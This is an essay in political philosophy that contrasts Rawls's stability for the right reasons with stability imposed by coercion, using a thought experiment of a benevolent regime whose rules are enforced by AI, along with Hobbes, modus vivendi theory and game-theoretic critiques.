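# Stability for the Right Reasons and Stability Enforced by AI

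## Two ways a political order can last

In political philosophy, the problem of stability is how a just society could stay just from one generation to the next. One answer is coercion, where people follow fair rules because they will be punished for breaking them. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) wanted a different answer, in which people who grow up under just institutions come to support them of their own accord. He developed it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999) and gave it a new basis in *Political Liberalism* (1993; later edition 2005). When Rawls wrote, any ruler who meant to control a population by force needed a great many people to watch and punish it. Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do much of that work. A regime might then last whether or not its subjects supported it, which would make it less clear what purpose Rawls's demand for their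 support serves.

Rawls called his theory justice as fairness. Its principles are the ones people would agree on if they had to choose the terms of their society without knowing their place in it. They give everyone equal basic liberties, including political ones, and limit inequalities of income, wealth and position. Rawls's ideal is a *well-ordered society*, in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice, knows that the others accept them, and knows that the main institutions satisfy them. He rules out any conception of justice that would work well only while people did not generally know it was in force.

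Members of such a society have a *sense of justice*, a settled disposition to judge and act from principles of justice for their own sake. Someone who pays a tax because it is her fair share acts from this sense, while a neighbour who pays the same tax because he fears an audit may not have it.

A conception of justice passes Rawls's *stability test* if it could win the willing support of people who live under institutions built on it. He calls a conception that fails "seriously defective", whatever its other attractions. One conception is more stable than another if it produces a stronger sense of justice and its institutions give people less temptation to act unjustly. Rawls does not treat the criterion as decisive, and he mentions a moral theory that leaves it out, which some readers attribute to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. On this reading, Bentham held both that society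 should maximise the sum of well-being and that people only ever pursue their own interests. If both were true, nobody could have an effective sense of justice, and the best a legislator could do would be to arrange incentives so that selfish people produced the general good without caring about it. Rawls treats this as an unusual limiting case and doubts that it was Bentham's view.

### What it is that lasts

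The word "stable" can describe a regime, a conception of justice or a just arrangement. Klosko (2015) explains in *Rawls, Weithman, and the Stability of Liberal Democracy* that a regime is stable in the ordinary political sense if it faces no serious extra-legal opposition, such as an insurgency, a coup or a breakaway province. A conception of justice is stable if living under institutions that embody it leads people to want to uphold them. *Stability, Political and Conception*, a reply to the Rawls scholar Paul Weithman, calls this "conception stability" and keeps "political stability" for regimes and social systems.

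A just arrangement is stable if it corrects departures from justice. Rawls takes this idea from the general study of systems. A system is in equilibrium when its state will persist unless something outside disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable if a disturbance sets off forces within the system that bring it back, and unstable if those forces carry it further away. A society can therefore change its institutions a good deal and still be stable. Suppose that fortunes grow over fifty years until a few families can buy elections. If citizens who care about fair elections then win new laws on inheritance and campaign money, the society has been stable in Rawls's sense throughout, because it has returned to justice.

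One of these things can last without another. A totalitarian regime can go for decades without serious opposition even though its laws are grossly unjust. A small republic might have the wholehearted allegiance of every citizen and still fall to an invading army, which would be no fault in its conception of justice (Rawls makes an exception for outside shocks that are too great). The awkward case is a society in which a guardian steps in whenever shares become unfair or an official abuses his position, and the citizens neither help nor care. The arrangement keeps returning to justice, but nobody has come to support the conception of justice behind it.

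Rawls writes that forces within the system must correct the deviations, and that the citizens' sense of justice has a fundamental role among those forces. Whether the guardian's society is stable in his sense therefore depends largely on whether the guardian belongs to "the system". Weithman's distinction between inherent and imposed stability settles the matter. A just order has *inherent stability* if it keeps and restores itself through its citizens' own allegiance. An order has *imposed stability* if the threat of sanctions keeps it in place, as in Thomas Hobbes's argument for an absolute sovereign. The guardian's society has at most imposed stability, even if the constitution lists the guardian among its offices.

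### The same behaviour by two routes

An example shows how each kind of stability works. A hundred citizens can each pay 10 into a common fund for something worth three times its cost, such as a flood wall. Everyone shares the benefit equally, whether or not they paid. If all of them pay, the fund's 1,000 produces a benefit worth 3,000, so each citizen gets back 30 and gains 20. If one citizen keeps his 10 while the other 99 pay, the total benefit drops to 2,970 and his share to 29.7. Since he spent nothing, he is 9.7 better off than if he had paid.

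| What one citizen nets | The other 99 pay | None of the other 99 pay |
|---|---|---|
| He pays | 20 | −9.7 |
| He does not pay | 29.7 | 0 |

He is 9.7 better off keeping the money in either column. If all hundred reason this way, they end with nothing, although each could have had 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and Rawls regarded such problems as one of the main threats to a just scheme of cooperation.

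A fine changes the calculation. Let F be the fine and p the probability that the authorities detect a citizen who has not paid. If he cares only about his average gain, he will pay when the expected fine, pF, exceeds the 9.7 he saves by not paying. With p at 0.1, the fine has to exceed 97, which is nearly five times what the whole scheme is worth to him. With p at 0.5, it has to exceed 19.4. When detection is certain, any fine above 9.7 is enough, so the authorities could deter him just by taking the 10 he withheld. Better detection therefore allows milder penalties. The formula leaves out who does the detecting and collecting, and why those people go along with it.

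A sense of justice also leads all hundred citizens to pay, but without the fine. A just citizen prefers to pay her share if she has some assurance that the others will pay theirs. This condition is reasonable because, as the right-hand column shows, a lone contributor loses 9.7 and only gives 0.3 to each of the ninety-nine people who paid nothing. In a well-ordered society she has this assurance, because everyone knows that citizens generally have an effective sense of justice.

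No one could tell from the fund's accounts alone which society they came from. But if detection failed and p stayed at zero for a year, citizens who had paid only because of the fine would stop paying, while the just citizens would continue, at least until they began to doubt one another.

Actual societies use both routes, so Klosko thinks Weithman's contrast is too sharp. He cites estimates that voluntary tax compliance was 83.1 per cent in the United States in 2006, about 78 per cent in the United Kingdom in 2003, and about 62 per cent in Italy in 2002. These are stable democracies where most people cooperate and the state coerces some of the rest. The figures are weaker evidence about motives than they look, because someone who pays on time for fear of an audit can count as a voluntary payer.

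Klosko's other argument comes from Rawls's text. Rawls allows that even in a well-ordered society there may be people for whom acting justly is not a good, and that penalties will have to hold them to the rules. He expects the authorities to use these penalties rarely, and he says that their main purpose is to let citizens trust one another. Weithman treats this assurance as their only purpose. Klosko replies that a main purpose need not be the only one, and Rawls's text seems to support him. Rawls's ideal is therefore compatible with some coercion, but it excludes an order that most citizens would desert if the coercion stopped.

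### Citizens who disagree about religion and philosophy

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that members of a well-ordered society would come to see acting justly as part of their own good, and he pictured them as fairly alike in their basic moral beliefs. He later decided that this account of stability was inconsistent with the rest of his theory. Scholars disagree about exactly where the inconsistency lay, but most explanations centre on pluralism. Under free institutions, people think for themselves and arrive at different religions and philosophies. A society that respected the liberties in Rawls's own principles would therefore tend to lose the moral uniformity that its stability was supposed to depend on. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) calls this diversity a permanent feature of modern democracies. He holds that only the oppressive use of state power could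 keep a whole people agreed on one comprehensive doctrine, meaning a view that covers what is valuable in human life as well as how to arrange its politics. In *Political Liberalism*, citizens therefore need to agree only on a political conception of justice, which applies to the main political, social and economic institutions and doesn't try to settle the larger questions.

Rawls hoped that people could reach an *overlapping consensus* on such a political conception of justice, each supporting it from within their own religious or philosophical outlook. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist, for example, might all uphold freedom of conscience, each for reasons the other two reject. Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, a settlement that each party keeps only while the balance of power makes it advantageous.

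Suppose the members of two faiths each want the law to establish their own church. Each side values victory at 100, defeat at −100 and mutual toleration at 0, and a struggle subtracts 40 whoever wins. Let a side's chance of winning equal its share of the population. At 50/50 each side can expect 50 − 50 − 40 = −40 from a struggle, so both tolerate the other. A few generations later the split is 80/20, and the larger side can expect 80 − 20 − 40 = 20. Struggle became the better option for it once its share passed 70 per cent. It now has reason to end the truce because its share of the population has grown, although nobody's beliefs about God or toleration have changed.

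If the members of the larger faith instead believe that worship has no value unless people give it freely, they have their own reason for toleration, and it is as good a reason at 80 per cent as it was at 50. For Rawls, the distinguishing feature of an overlapping consensus is that the people who support the political conception would go on supporting it if their own view became dominant. He called the result *stability for the right reasons*, meaning stability that rests on citizens' moral commitment to a shared political conception of justice.

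Young, in *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation*, doubts that moral commitment is so dependable. If a believer holds some part of her faith more firmly than she holds the political conception, a shift in power may lead her to think it right, even obligatory, to impose her faith on everyone. Rawls admits this could happen but thinks it unlikely. Young's warning against treating allegiance as permanent is fair, but a commitment that might weaken under strain still differs from a bargain that lapses as soon as the balance of power changes. The believers in Young's example would have to change their minds about imposing their faith before they broke the peace.

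### A benevolent regime with AI enforcement

An imaginary case makes it easier to discuss whether a regime could do without any such commitment. A few controllers rule a country and treat everyone well. The distribution of income and wealth would satisfy Rawls's *difference principle*, which permits inequalities only where they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. People worship, marry, travel and choose their work as they like, but they have no political liberty. They cannot vote, stand for office or form a party, and they have no procedure for removing the controllers. AI systems enforce the rules by detecting breaches and applying the penalties.

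Most subjects of this regime obey it but withhold *endorsement*, which is acceptance of a regime's principles and of its right to rule. A subject can also be content without endorsing the regime. A woman in this country might enjoy her life and think her income fair, and still deny that the controllers have any right to govern her.

The country is unjust by Rawls's standards, because his principles include equal political liberties and its subjects have none. It therefore cannot show what happens when a society is fully just and lacks only support. But it gives people much of what a just society would and lacks political liberty and endorsement, so it can be used to ask what those two contribute. The controllers also have no modus vivendi with their subjects, who hold no power that the controllers need to bargain with. If the order is stable, its stability is imposed, though not necessarily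 by harsh means. In terms of the common fund, the controllers have brought p close to 1, and a fine of 10 keeps everybody paying.

This description leaves open how long such a regime would last, though some accounts of stability imply that it could not last long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, no social order can be stable for long unless most citizens willingly obey the law. Rawls's own 1987 claim is only that an enduring *democratic* regime needs the free and willing support of a substantial majority of at least its politically active citizens. The controllers do not run a democracy, so his claim does not cover their regime. The encyclopedia's broader claim is empirical, and it could be false of a regime that did not rely on human police, even if it were true of every regime that did.

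Rawls would not have accepted the regime's survival, however long, as a solution to his problem. In a passage of *Political Liberalism* that Young quotes, he denies that the problem of stability is one of using workable sanctions to bring people who reject a conception of justice to share it or comply with it, "as if the task were to find ways to impose that conception" once its advocates are convinced that it is sound. His objection applies even to sanctions that work. Stability, as he understands it, has to come from citizens who have sufficient motives of the appropriate kind, which does not include paying because the machine always catches those who don't.

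## The view that only citizens' own allegiance will do

Rawls calls a conception of justice "seriously defective" if it fails the stability test. He thought that principles of justice are the terms on which people live with one another, and that people have to be able to keep such terms willingly. Without that argument, the defect is not obvious, because principles of justice might be correct whether or not anybody feels moved to follow them, just as a doctor's advice to stop smoking is good even if most patients ignore it.

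Part of Rawls's case comes from the choice he imagines at the start of his theory, in which people select principles without knowing what place in society they will have. They choose once and for all, and he holds that they cannot in good faith agree to terms they expect to be unable to keep. Suppose that a hundred people are comparing two arrangements. One gives ninety of them an income of 100 and ten an income of 20. The other gives everyone 90. The unequal arrangement has the larger total, 9,200 against 9,000, so a utilitarian who measured well-being by income would choose it. The ten poorest would then live on 20 instead of 90 so that ninety richer people could each have 10 more. Rawls doubted that people in this position could willingly support such an arrangement, because they would have to identify very closely with the interests of people who already had more. An efficient police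 force could make the ten comply, but nobody who knew she might be one of them could sincerely have promised to do so.

### Cooperation and coordination

The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil has an argument for the same conclusion that starts from what principles of justice are for:

1. Principles of justice state fair terms of cooperation among the members of a society.
2. People cooperate when they act together from principles that they share.
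3. Threats can make people's behaviour fit together, but people who comply only because of a threat are not acting from shared principles. The threat merely coordinates what they do.
4. If people could not willingly keep certain terms, then threats could coordinate their behaviour but they could not cooperate on those terms.
5. Terms on which people could not cooperate are not fair terms of cooperation, and so they are not principles of justice.

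Much of this depends on the difference between cooperation and coordination, which Rawls also draws in *Political Liberalism*. He says that coordinated activity can be directed by orders from a central authority, while people who cooperate follow public rules that they accept as proper for regulating their conduct.

In the flood wall example, a hundred citizens might each pay 10 because a machine catches everyone who does not. The wall gets built, but each citizen is responding to the machine, and would also obey if it fined people for refusing to dig holes and fill them in again. In a society where people have a sense of justice, a citizen pays because she accepts that those who benefit from a wall should share its cost. If her neighbour does not pay, she can tell him what he has done wrong by appealing to a rule that he accepts too.

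If the argument is sound, better enforcement cannot save a conception of justice that fails the stability test. The certainty of being caught makes people's behaviour more dependable but does not change their reasons for it. A Rawlsian therefore does not need to predict that an enforced order will collapse or that machines will be unable to police it.

The argument is less effective against someone who only wants peace and prosperity. Such a person can agree that the fined citizens are not cooperating and ask what is so bad about coordination. (The philosopher G. A. Cohen went further and held that stability is alien to justice, a claim Weithman answers in *Rescuing justice and stability*.) The Rawlsian has to reply that free and equal people owe one another more than coordination. That is a moral claim, and the meaning of the word "cooperation" cannot establish it.

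### Why a truce is not enough

A large enough fine can deter free riding, because the free rider doesn't object to the rule and only wants an exemption from it.

A modus vivendi breaks down for another reason, a shift in power. When the larger of the two churches outgrew the truce, it wanted different terms and could impose them, whereas a quiet cheater would have wanted the truce to continue. Better detection would not have helped, because the larger church would have acted openly. Fines would not have helped either, since a faction that can rewrite the law can also decide who pays them. Only a power above both churches could have held the larger one to the truce, which is roughly what Hobbes wanted from a sovereign.

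Rawls's alternative, an overlapping consensus, is supposed to come about in two stages. Citizens first work out a political conception of justice from ideas already present in a democratic culture, such as the idea that citizens are free and equal. Each of them then fits that conception into her own religious or philosophical outlook. Thrasher and Vallier (2013) explain in *The Fragility of Consensus* that the fit can be fairly loose. A citizen's outlook may support the political conception or just not conflict with it, and political reasons need only *normally* outweigh whatever in her outlook opposes them. Rawls leaves it to each citizen, not the state, to decide how to make the connection.

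Citizens come to support the political conception through experience as well as argument. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls writes that they acquire their sense of justice by "growing up under and participating in just institutions". The word "participating" matters for the test case of the benevolent regime with AI enforcement, because its subjects grow up under institutions that treat them well but take no part in running them.

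Every state coerces people, including some who disagree with its laws, so Rawls also needed an account of when it may do so. His *principle of legitimacy* holds that political power is justified only when it accords with a constitution that all citizens can endorse on the basis of principles and ideals acceptable to them as reasoning human beings. The related *criterion of reciprocity* requires people who propose terms of cooperation to think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, and not because they are dominated, manipulated, or in a weaker political or social position.

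The principle of legitimacy connects the justification of power with the stability of the society that exercises it. If a law forbids a man to break up another faith's services, the state can give him a reason that he shares with the worshippers, which is that citizens are equal and none may dictate another's religion. That reason justifies the law to him and, if he accepts it, also gives him a motive to obey when nobody is watching. A sanction can also give him a motive, but it does not show him that the law is justified.

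### Benevolent absolutism

Rawls had a category for countries much like the test case. In *The Law of Peoples*, which concerns the foreign policy of liberal societies, he distinguishes five types of domestic society. There are liberal peoples, "decent" peoples that are not liberal, outlaw states, societies burdened by unfavourable conditions, and benevolent absolutisms. Rawls writes in his introduction that benevolent absolutisms "honor human rights", and later that they honour "most human rights". He gives the same reason in both places for denying that they are well-ordered, which is that they do not allow their members a meaningful role in making political decisions. ("Well-ordered" has a wider sense here than in *A Theory of Justice*, since it covers both liberal and decent peoples.)

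Rawls's list of human rights is short enough for the controllers to respect all of it, and it does not include a right to vote. It includes life, with the means of subsistence and security; freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation; enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought; personal property; and a legal system that treats similar cases similarly. An AI system might meet that last requirement rather well.

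For Rawls, decent peoples do not need to give everyone an equal vote. His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where people belong to groups, each represented by a body in a "consultation hierarchy". Members may dissent, and officials must reply respectfully and address the merits of their objections. Judges and other officials must sincerely and reasonably believe that the law follows an idea of the common good, and be willing to defend it publicly on that basis. Rawls thinks that people in these conditions will see their legal duties as fitting their own idea of the common good and not as "mere commands imposed by force". He considers this a decent scheme of political and social cooperation, even though Kazanistan falls short of liberal justice.

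The controllers therefore cannot complain that the Rawlsian view condemns every government that is not a democracy. Their regime lacks even what Kazanistan has. A woman who breaks a rule can find out which rule it was and what the penalty is. If she thinks the rule itself is wrong, there is no body to which she can take her objection and no official who owes her an answer. (A version of the regime with Kazanistan's consultative bodies would be a harder case.)

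*Benevolent absolutism* (2014), an entry in a Cambridge reference work on Rawls, concludes that a benevolent absolutism is a benevolent exercise of power and not a genuine scheme of social cooperation. It holds that cooperation requires people to exchange reasons as well as benefits, whereas political decisions in such a society pass only from rulers to subjects. This conclusion goes further than Rawls's own text. He describes human rights as necessary conditions of any cooperation and calls a society that regularly violates them a slave system, but he doesn't say what to call a society that respects them and excludes its members from politics. The conclusion is still a reasonable extension of his view, because the controllers' rule over their subjects is close to the central authority that he contrasts with cooperation.

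The entry also holds that members of a benevolent absolutism could not voluntarily affirm its principles, solely because they have no say in political decisions. This seems too strong, since people often come to affirm rules they had no part in making, as many citizens do with a constitution written centuries before they were born. A safer claim is that in a benevolent absolutism nothing depends on whether people affirm the rules, since they could not change the rules if they stopped affirming them.

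The controllers might answer that their principles could pass the stability test, since their subjects have fair incomes and freedom of worship and may well come to like the arrangement. But the arrangement also includes the principle that a few people rule and nobody may remove them. To meet the criterion of reciprocity, the controllers would have to think it reasonable for their subjects to accept this principle *as free and equal citizens*, although accepting it means giving up political equality. The criterion excludes acceptance by people who go along with the principle because of their inferior political position. On the Rawlsian view, then, the regime's stability would be imposed even if it lasted for centuries with a contented population.

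### "Their nature is their misfortune"

Rawls's treatment of people for whom acting justly is not a good creates a difficulty for this view. Near the end of *A Theory of Justice*, he grants that just arrangements do not fully suit their nature, and that they will be less happy than if they could affirm their sense of justice. But he says that "their nature is their misfortune", and he does not think these facts count against penalising them.

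A defender of the controllers could also say that subjects who withhold their support are at fault. If that reply were always good enough, every conception of justice would pass the stability test, because any lack of support would be the people's fault. Rawls must explain why a lack of willing support ever counts against the principles.

Pallikkathayil's argument supplies an answer. If a few people cannot support the principles, everyone else can still act together from them, so the principles remain the terms of an actual or possible scheme of cooperation. If people in general cannot support them, no group could cooperate on those terms. The comparison with the doctor's advice then fails, because advice that nobody follows can still be true about what would make people healthy, while terms on which nobody can cooperate cannot serve the purpose of principles of justice.

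Rawls's remarks about method also support this view. In *The Law of Peoples* he adopts Rousseau's aim of "taking men as they are and laws as they might be". If we take human psychology as fixed and laws as changeable, a widespread failure of support is a reason to look for other laws. Rawls also holds that the more people there are for whom justice is not a good, the more a society has to rely on penalties. He thinks it remains rational to keep the principles unless they are so unstable that some other conception would be preferable.

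However, why people refuse their support matters as well as how many do. The ten people living on 20 in the earlier example are also a small minority, but it would be outrageous to tell them that their nature was their misfortune. They refuse because of what the arrangement demands of them, and they would gladly support one that gave everybody 90. The people Rawls has in mind, by contrast, would find *any* fair terms a burden.

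This still leaves the unfortunate few in an awkward position. By the standard of the cooperation argument, penalties merely coordinate their behaviour, so they live among their fellow citizens somewhat as the controllers' subjects live under the controllers. But a Rawlsian can say that it would be reasonable for the few to accept the terms, even though they do not, and that they have the same political rights as anyone else. The controllers cannot say either to their subjects. Most people in the test case withhold endorsement, and nothing suggests that they would reject fair terms that included political liberty.

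### Doubts about whether allegiance would hold

Even if citizens do support just institutions from their own sense of justice, several philosophers who use game theory doubt that this would keep a society stable. If they are right, Rawls's conception may fail the test he set for it.

Thrasher and Vallier start from the fact that just citizens want to comply only if others will. They imagine two segments of the population, each choosing whether to comply with principles of justice or pursue its own good without them. In each cell, the first number is segment A's payoff and the second is segment B's.

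| | B complies | B does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| A does not comply | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

Here A does best by making the same choice as B, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma of the common fund, keeping the money was better whatever the others did. Let q be the probability that B complies. A can expect 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q from complying and 3 from not complying, so A should comply only if q is above one half. Just citizens who come to doubt one another could therefore abandon just institutions even though they would all prefer to keep them.

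Penalties can provide some assurance, but Thrasher and Vallier argue that law by itself can only make people comply. Rawls relies mainly on *public reason*, the practice of arguing about fundamental political questions in terms that all citizens can accept. A citizen who argues this way gives others evidence that she supports the shared conception of justice. Rawls at first wanted citizens to leave their religious and philosophical doctrines out of such arguments. He later allowed them to introduce these doctrines at any time, provided that they offered sufficient political reasons in due course.

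Thrasher and Vallier think that this permission makes the evidence too hard to interpret. When someone defends a restriction on abortion in religious language, her listeners may not be able to tell whether she is expressing a shared political value in her own terms or rejecting the shared conception. They call this problem noise. The mistakes can then spread, because people who see others losing confidence may take that as information and lose confidence themselves. Thrasher and Vallier compare this to laboratory markets in which people kept trading an asset after its underlying value had fallen to zero.

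The experimental evidence for Thrasher and Vallier's mechanism is mixed. In the studies they cite, talking beforehand generally makes people more likely to cooperate, but the effect weakens as interactions increase. In one experiment, cooperation fell when players could talk before every round. Thrasher and Vallier acknowledge that such experiments usually involve small groups with little at stake. The comparison with asset markets also has limits, because a trader can profit by selling a worthless asset to someone else, while a just citizen gains nothing similar by spreading unfounded distrust.

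In *The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis* (2019), Hun Chung thinks that the problem among reasonable people is easy to solve. If everyone prefers to cooperate with cooperators, one person can cooperate first, and the other's best reply is to cooperate too. This argument is convincing for two people who can see each other's moves, but less so for millions who cannot. Chung thinks the danger comes from people who want to impose their doctrine on everyone else and who gain political office.

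In his model, two officials are changing a constitution in a way that will be practically irreversible. One is reasonable, and she does not know whether the other is. If both cooperate, they preserve justice, which is worth J to her. If she cooperates and he turns out to be a would-be oppressor, he subjugates her at a cost of S. If she refuses to cooperate, she gets 1 when he cooperates and 0 when he does not. Let x be the probability that he is unreasonable, and suppose that he will cooperate if he is reasonable. Cooperating is worth (1 − x)J − xS to her, while refusing is worth 1 − x. She does better by refusing whenever x is greater than

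(J − 1) / (J + S − 1).

With J at 3 and S at 4, the threshold is one third. If she dreads subjugation more, so that S rises to 8, the threshold falls to one fifth. Because Chung assumes that subjugation is worse than justice is good, the threshold is always below one half, so a government with a clear majority of reasonable officials can still break down. Public reason does not help in the model, since an official who wants to impose his own doctrine can use the language of shared values without penalty.

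The result depends on some strong assumptions. Real officials have records that others can judge them by, and constitutional changes usually need the agreement of more than two people. Chung chose a single irreversible decision to model a crisis, and he excludes penalties because they could not effectively restrain officials in that position. His earlier article, *The Instability of John Rawls's "Stability for the Right Reasons"* (2017), reaches the more drastic result that an arbitrarily small number of non-compliers can completely destabilise a well-ordered society if people fall even slightly short of full common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. No large society has ever had that, so the result may show more about how demanding Rawls's ideal is than about how long actual just institutions would last.

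*In Search of a Stable Consensus* defends Rawls against the critics by arguing that the problem can be solved if citizens are "community-based reasoners". Roughly, people who know they belong to the same community may expect one another to draw similar conclusions from the same public events, so they do not need a fresh declaration of loyalty each time. People who have lived under the same courts and elections for decades probably reason this way. Weithman similarly thinks that citizens' confidence in one another builds over time and does not rest mainly on what they say about each issue. These replies work better against noise among just citizens than against Chung's officials, who can grow up in the same community and learn what their colleagues expect to hear.

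Thrasher and Vallier's remedy is to rely less on what citizens say to one another and more on public rules and institutions, which they compare to a traffic light. Drivers at a busy junction do not have to assure each other of their intentions, because each does best by following the light as long as the others do. Courts and legislatures could play the same part in a just society, and citizens would not need to know one another's reasons for following them. Thrasher and Vallier admit that something might be lost, such as fellow-feeling among citizens, but they think stability for the right reasons would survive.

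Whether it would survive depends on why people follow the institutions. Drivers can follow a traffic light to avoid a crash without sharing any principle, and an AI enforcement system could direct the subjects of the test case in much the same way. Thrasher and Vallier avoid this result by assuming that citizens recognise their courts as legitimate and have their own reasons to uphold the political conception behind them. Without that assumption, their remedy would give a just society only the kind of coordination the controllers already have.

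## The view that reliable enforcement is enough

A Rawlsian objects that the controllers only coordinate what their subjects do. An older tradition in political philosophy holds that this coordination is a government's main task. Its classic statement is *Leviathan* (1651), which Thomas Hobbes wrote during the English civil wars.

### Hobbes's sovereign

Hobbes starts with people who have no government. They are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. They want many of the same things, and each has some reason to attack first because he cannot be sure that the others won't.

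Such people can make agreements but cannot rely on them. Suppose a farmer lends his neighbour seed in spring in return for a share of the harvest. By autumn the neighbour has the grain and gains nothing by handing any over. The farmer can foresee this, so he keeps his seed, and they both lose a harvest they could have shared. Hobbes calls an agreement a covenant when one party trusts the other to perform later. He writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", so whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will.

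A sovereign, who may be one person or an assembly, punishes people who break their agreements. The neighbour now expects to lose more by keeping the grain than by sharing it, so the farmer can safely lend. Barakat (2020), in *Grounding Reasonableness in Rawls's Reading of Hobbes*, explains that Rawls took the sovereign to change the "background conditions" of people's decisions without changing their characters. People are as self-interested as before, but keeping their word is now rational.

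This explains why people would want some power over them. Hobbes also needs to explain why they should obey a power whose principles they reject. He answers that disagreement about principles is one cause of war. If subjects obeyed only the laws they judged to be good, their quarrels about what is good would become quarrels about whom to obey, and the sovereign would have settled nothing. Hobbes therefore lists the belief that private people may judge good and evil for themselves among the doctrines that destroy a commonwealth.

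In Hobbes's account, subjects create the sovereign by covenanting with one another. Because the sovereign is not a party to this covenant, his subjects cannot accuse him of breaking it. Hobbes also thinks that covenants made from fear are valid, whether the subjects feared each other or a conqueror. He admits that life under an unlimited ruler brings hardships, but he considers them slight compared with those of civil war.

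Hobbes's subjects keep a few liberties. Their obligation ends when the sovereign can no longer protect them, and a man may resist anyone who comes to kill him, even if the law has condemned him. But these liberties don't depend on whether subjects endorse the sovereign's rule. Hobbes would have few objections to the controllers in the test case. On his view, the woman who enjoys her life and denies that they have any right to govern her would be mistaken, because she owes them obedience in return for their protection.

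Rawls thought that history had refuted Hobbes. In a passage that Barakat quotes, he points out that constitutional democracies without a Hobbesian sovereign have existed and have not been noticeably less stable than absolute regimes. This is a good objection to the claim that people need an absolute sovereign, but the controllers only have to defend the claim that a powerful enough sovereign would be sufficient for stability, which the objection does not affect.

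### Peace among people who disagree

Modern defenders of modus vivendi share Hobbes's concern for peace but do not insist on an absolute ruler. The British philosopher John Gray is the best known. *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory* (Ferrara, 2018) examines Gray's *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), which contrasts two reasons for toleration. One is that toleration will help people eventually agree on the best way to live. The other is that it lets people live in peace even though they will never agree. Gray prefers the second. He thinks people will also go on disagreeing about ideals of justice, so he judges a regime by how well it mediates such conflicts. He accepts that many kinds of regime can do this.

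Gray also thinks that nearly every way of life has interests that make peaceful coexistence worth pursuing, so people do not need to share a reason for it. In a country with two rival churches, a merchant may keep the peace because he wants open markets, a priest because he fears his side would lose a struggle, and a believer because he thinks forced worship is worthless. Gray does not require the merchant and the priest to adopt the believer's reason.

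The political theorist John Horton thinks a modus vivendi can be more than a bare balance of forces. *Modus Vivendi, Consensus, and (Realist) Liberal Legitimacy* (Rossi, 2010) quotes a 2003 passage in which he calls it "a mix of morality and power". Horton thinks opponents of a law may sometimes find it easier to accept as a rough compromise, with gains and concessions on each side, than as the outcome of public reasoning. A party that has bargained can at least show its supporters what it gained.

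Rossi argues that a modus vivendi cannot make power legitimate if legitimacy comes from free consent. A modus vivendi only requires that the agreement hold, and an agreement can hold even if people made it at gunpoint or under the influence of propaganda. Its defenders could add a rule against coercion, but the rule would have to keep protecting people's autonomy when power shifted or intolerant beliefs spread. Rossi thinks any rule strong enough to do this would need about as much moral content as Rawls's idea of a reasonable citizen, which would turn the modus vivendi into something like an overlapping consensus.

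The obvious reply is to stop relying on consent. People need peace for almost everything else they want to do, so a government that keeps the peace serves them whether or not they would have agreed to it. Rossi accepts that such an argument may have merit but points out that it leaves no role for consent. His objection therefore works against people who want a modus vivendi to count as free agreement, but much less well against someone who judges a regime by its results.

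A theorist who cared only about peace would have to accept some terrible forms of it. Gray avoids this by saying that universal human values limit what counts as an acceptable modus vivendi. Ferrara calls this inconsistent and compares Gray to a pacifist who makes an exception for self-defence, and so really holds a strict theory of just war. The comparison is fair, but it weakens Gray's position less than Ferrara supposes. A strict theory of just war still differs greatly from a permissive one, and a short list of things no regime may do is much less than a full theory of justice.

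The controllers would probably satisfy such a list, since they persecute nobody and keep the peace between religions. But their regime is not much like the compromises Horton describes, because their subjects had nothing to bargain with and the controllers can take back whatever they grant. The English philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Ferrara discusses alongside Gray, would have asked more of them. Williams agreed with Hobbes that the first political question is how to secure order and safety, but he added that a state must offer the people it rules an acceptable justification of its power. He called this requirement the *basic legitimation demand* and held that successful domination is not a justification. The controllers could cite the safety and fair incomes they provide, but Williams thought that what people can accept varies with time and place, so a population that remembered elections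 might reasonably want more.

### How much coercion a democracy uses

Klosko argues that Weithman draws too sharp a line between inherent and imposed stability, and he can do so without sympathizing with absolute rule. The western democracies he describes use both willing cooperation and force, and apart from Northern Ireland they had faced almost no extra-legal opposition in the seventy years before he wrote. Klosko suggests that if anyone had to prove liberal democracy was possible, Franklin Roosevelt has a better claim to have done so than Rawls, because Roosevelt brought the United States through the Depression when respected commentators were proposing emergency dictatorship.

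Klosko thinks people can become good enough citizens in several ways. Families and associations may teach them to respect others and do their share, even if they never come to act from principles of justice for their own sake. Coercion makes up for whatever is missing, and some countries need more of it than others. Klosko therefore sees the difference between inherent and imposed stability as one of degree.

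The tax-compliance estimates he relies on are old, but the American rate seems to have changed little. It was 83.1 per cent in 2006, and the US Internal Revenue Service projected a rate of about 85 per cent for 2022.

These rates include people, perhaps a great many, who pay on time only because they fear an audit. The same agency has estimated that Americans misreport only about 1 per cent of income such as wages, which employers report to the government and withhold tax from, but about 55 per cent of income that nobody else reports. Honest mistakes, or differences between employees and the self-employed, may explain some of the gap, but it still suggests that much "voluntary" compliance depends on people expecting that someone will notice if they cheat. This weakens Klosko's evidence for willing cooperation but supports the more general view that enforcement matters a great deal in societies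 that most people regard as free.

In the common fund example, willingness and enforcement support each other. A citizen who keeps his 10 gains 9.7, whatever the others do. Suppose that officials have time to collect only ten fines a year, of 40 each, from evaders chosen at random. Each evader's risk then depends on how many others evade. The last column shows what happens if the officials can collect a hundred fines.

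| Citizens who do not pay | Expected fine if officials can collect 10 | Expected fine if officials can collect 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 38 | 10.5 | 40 |
| 50 | 8 | 40 |
| 100 | 4 | 40 |

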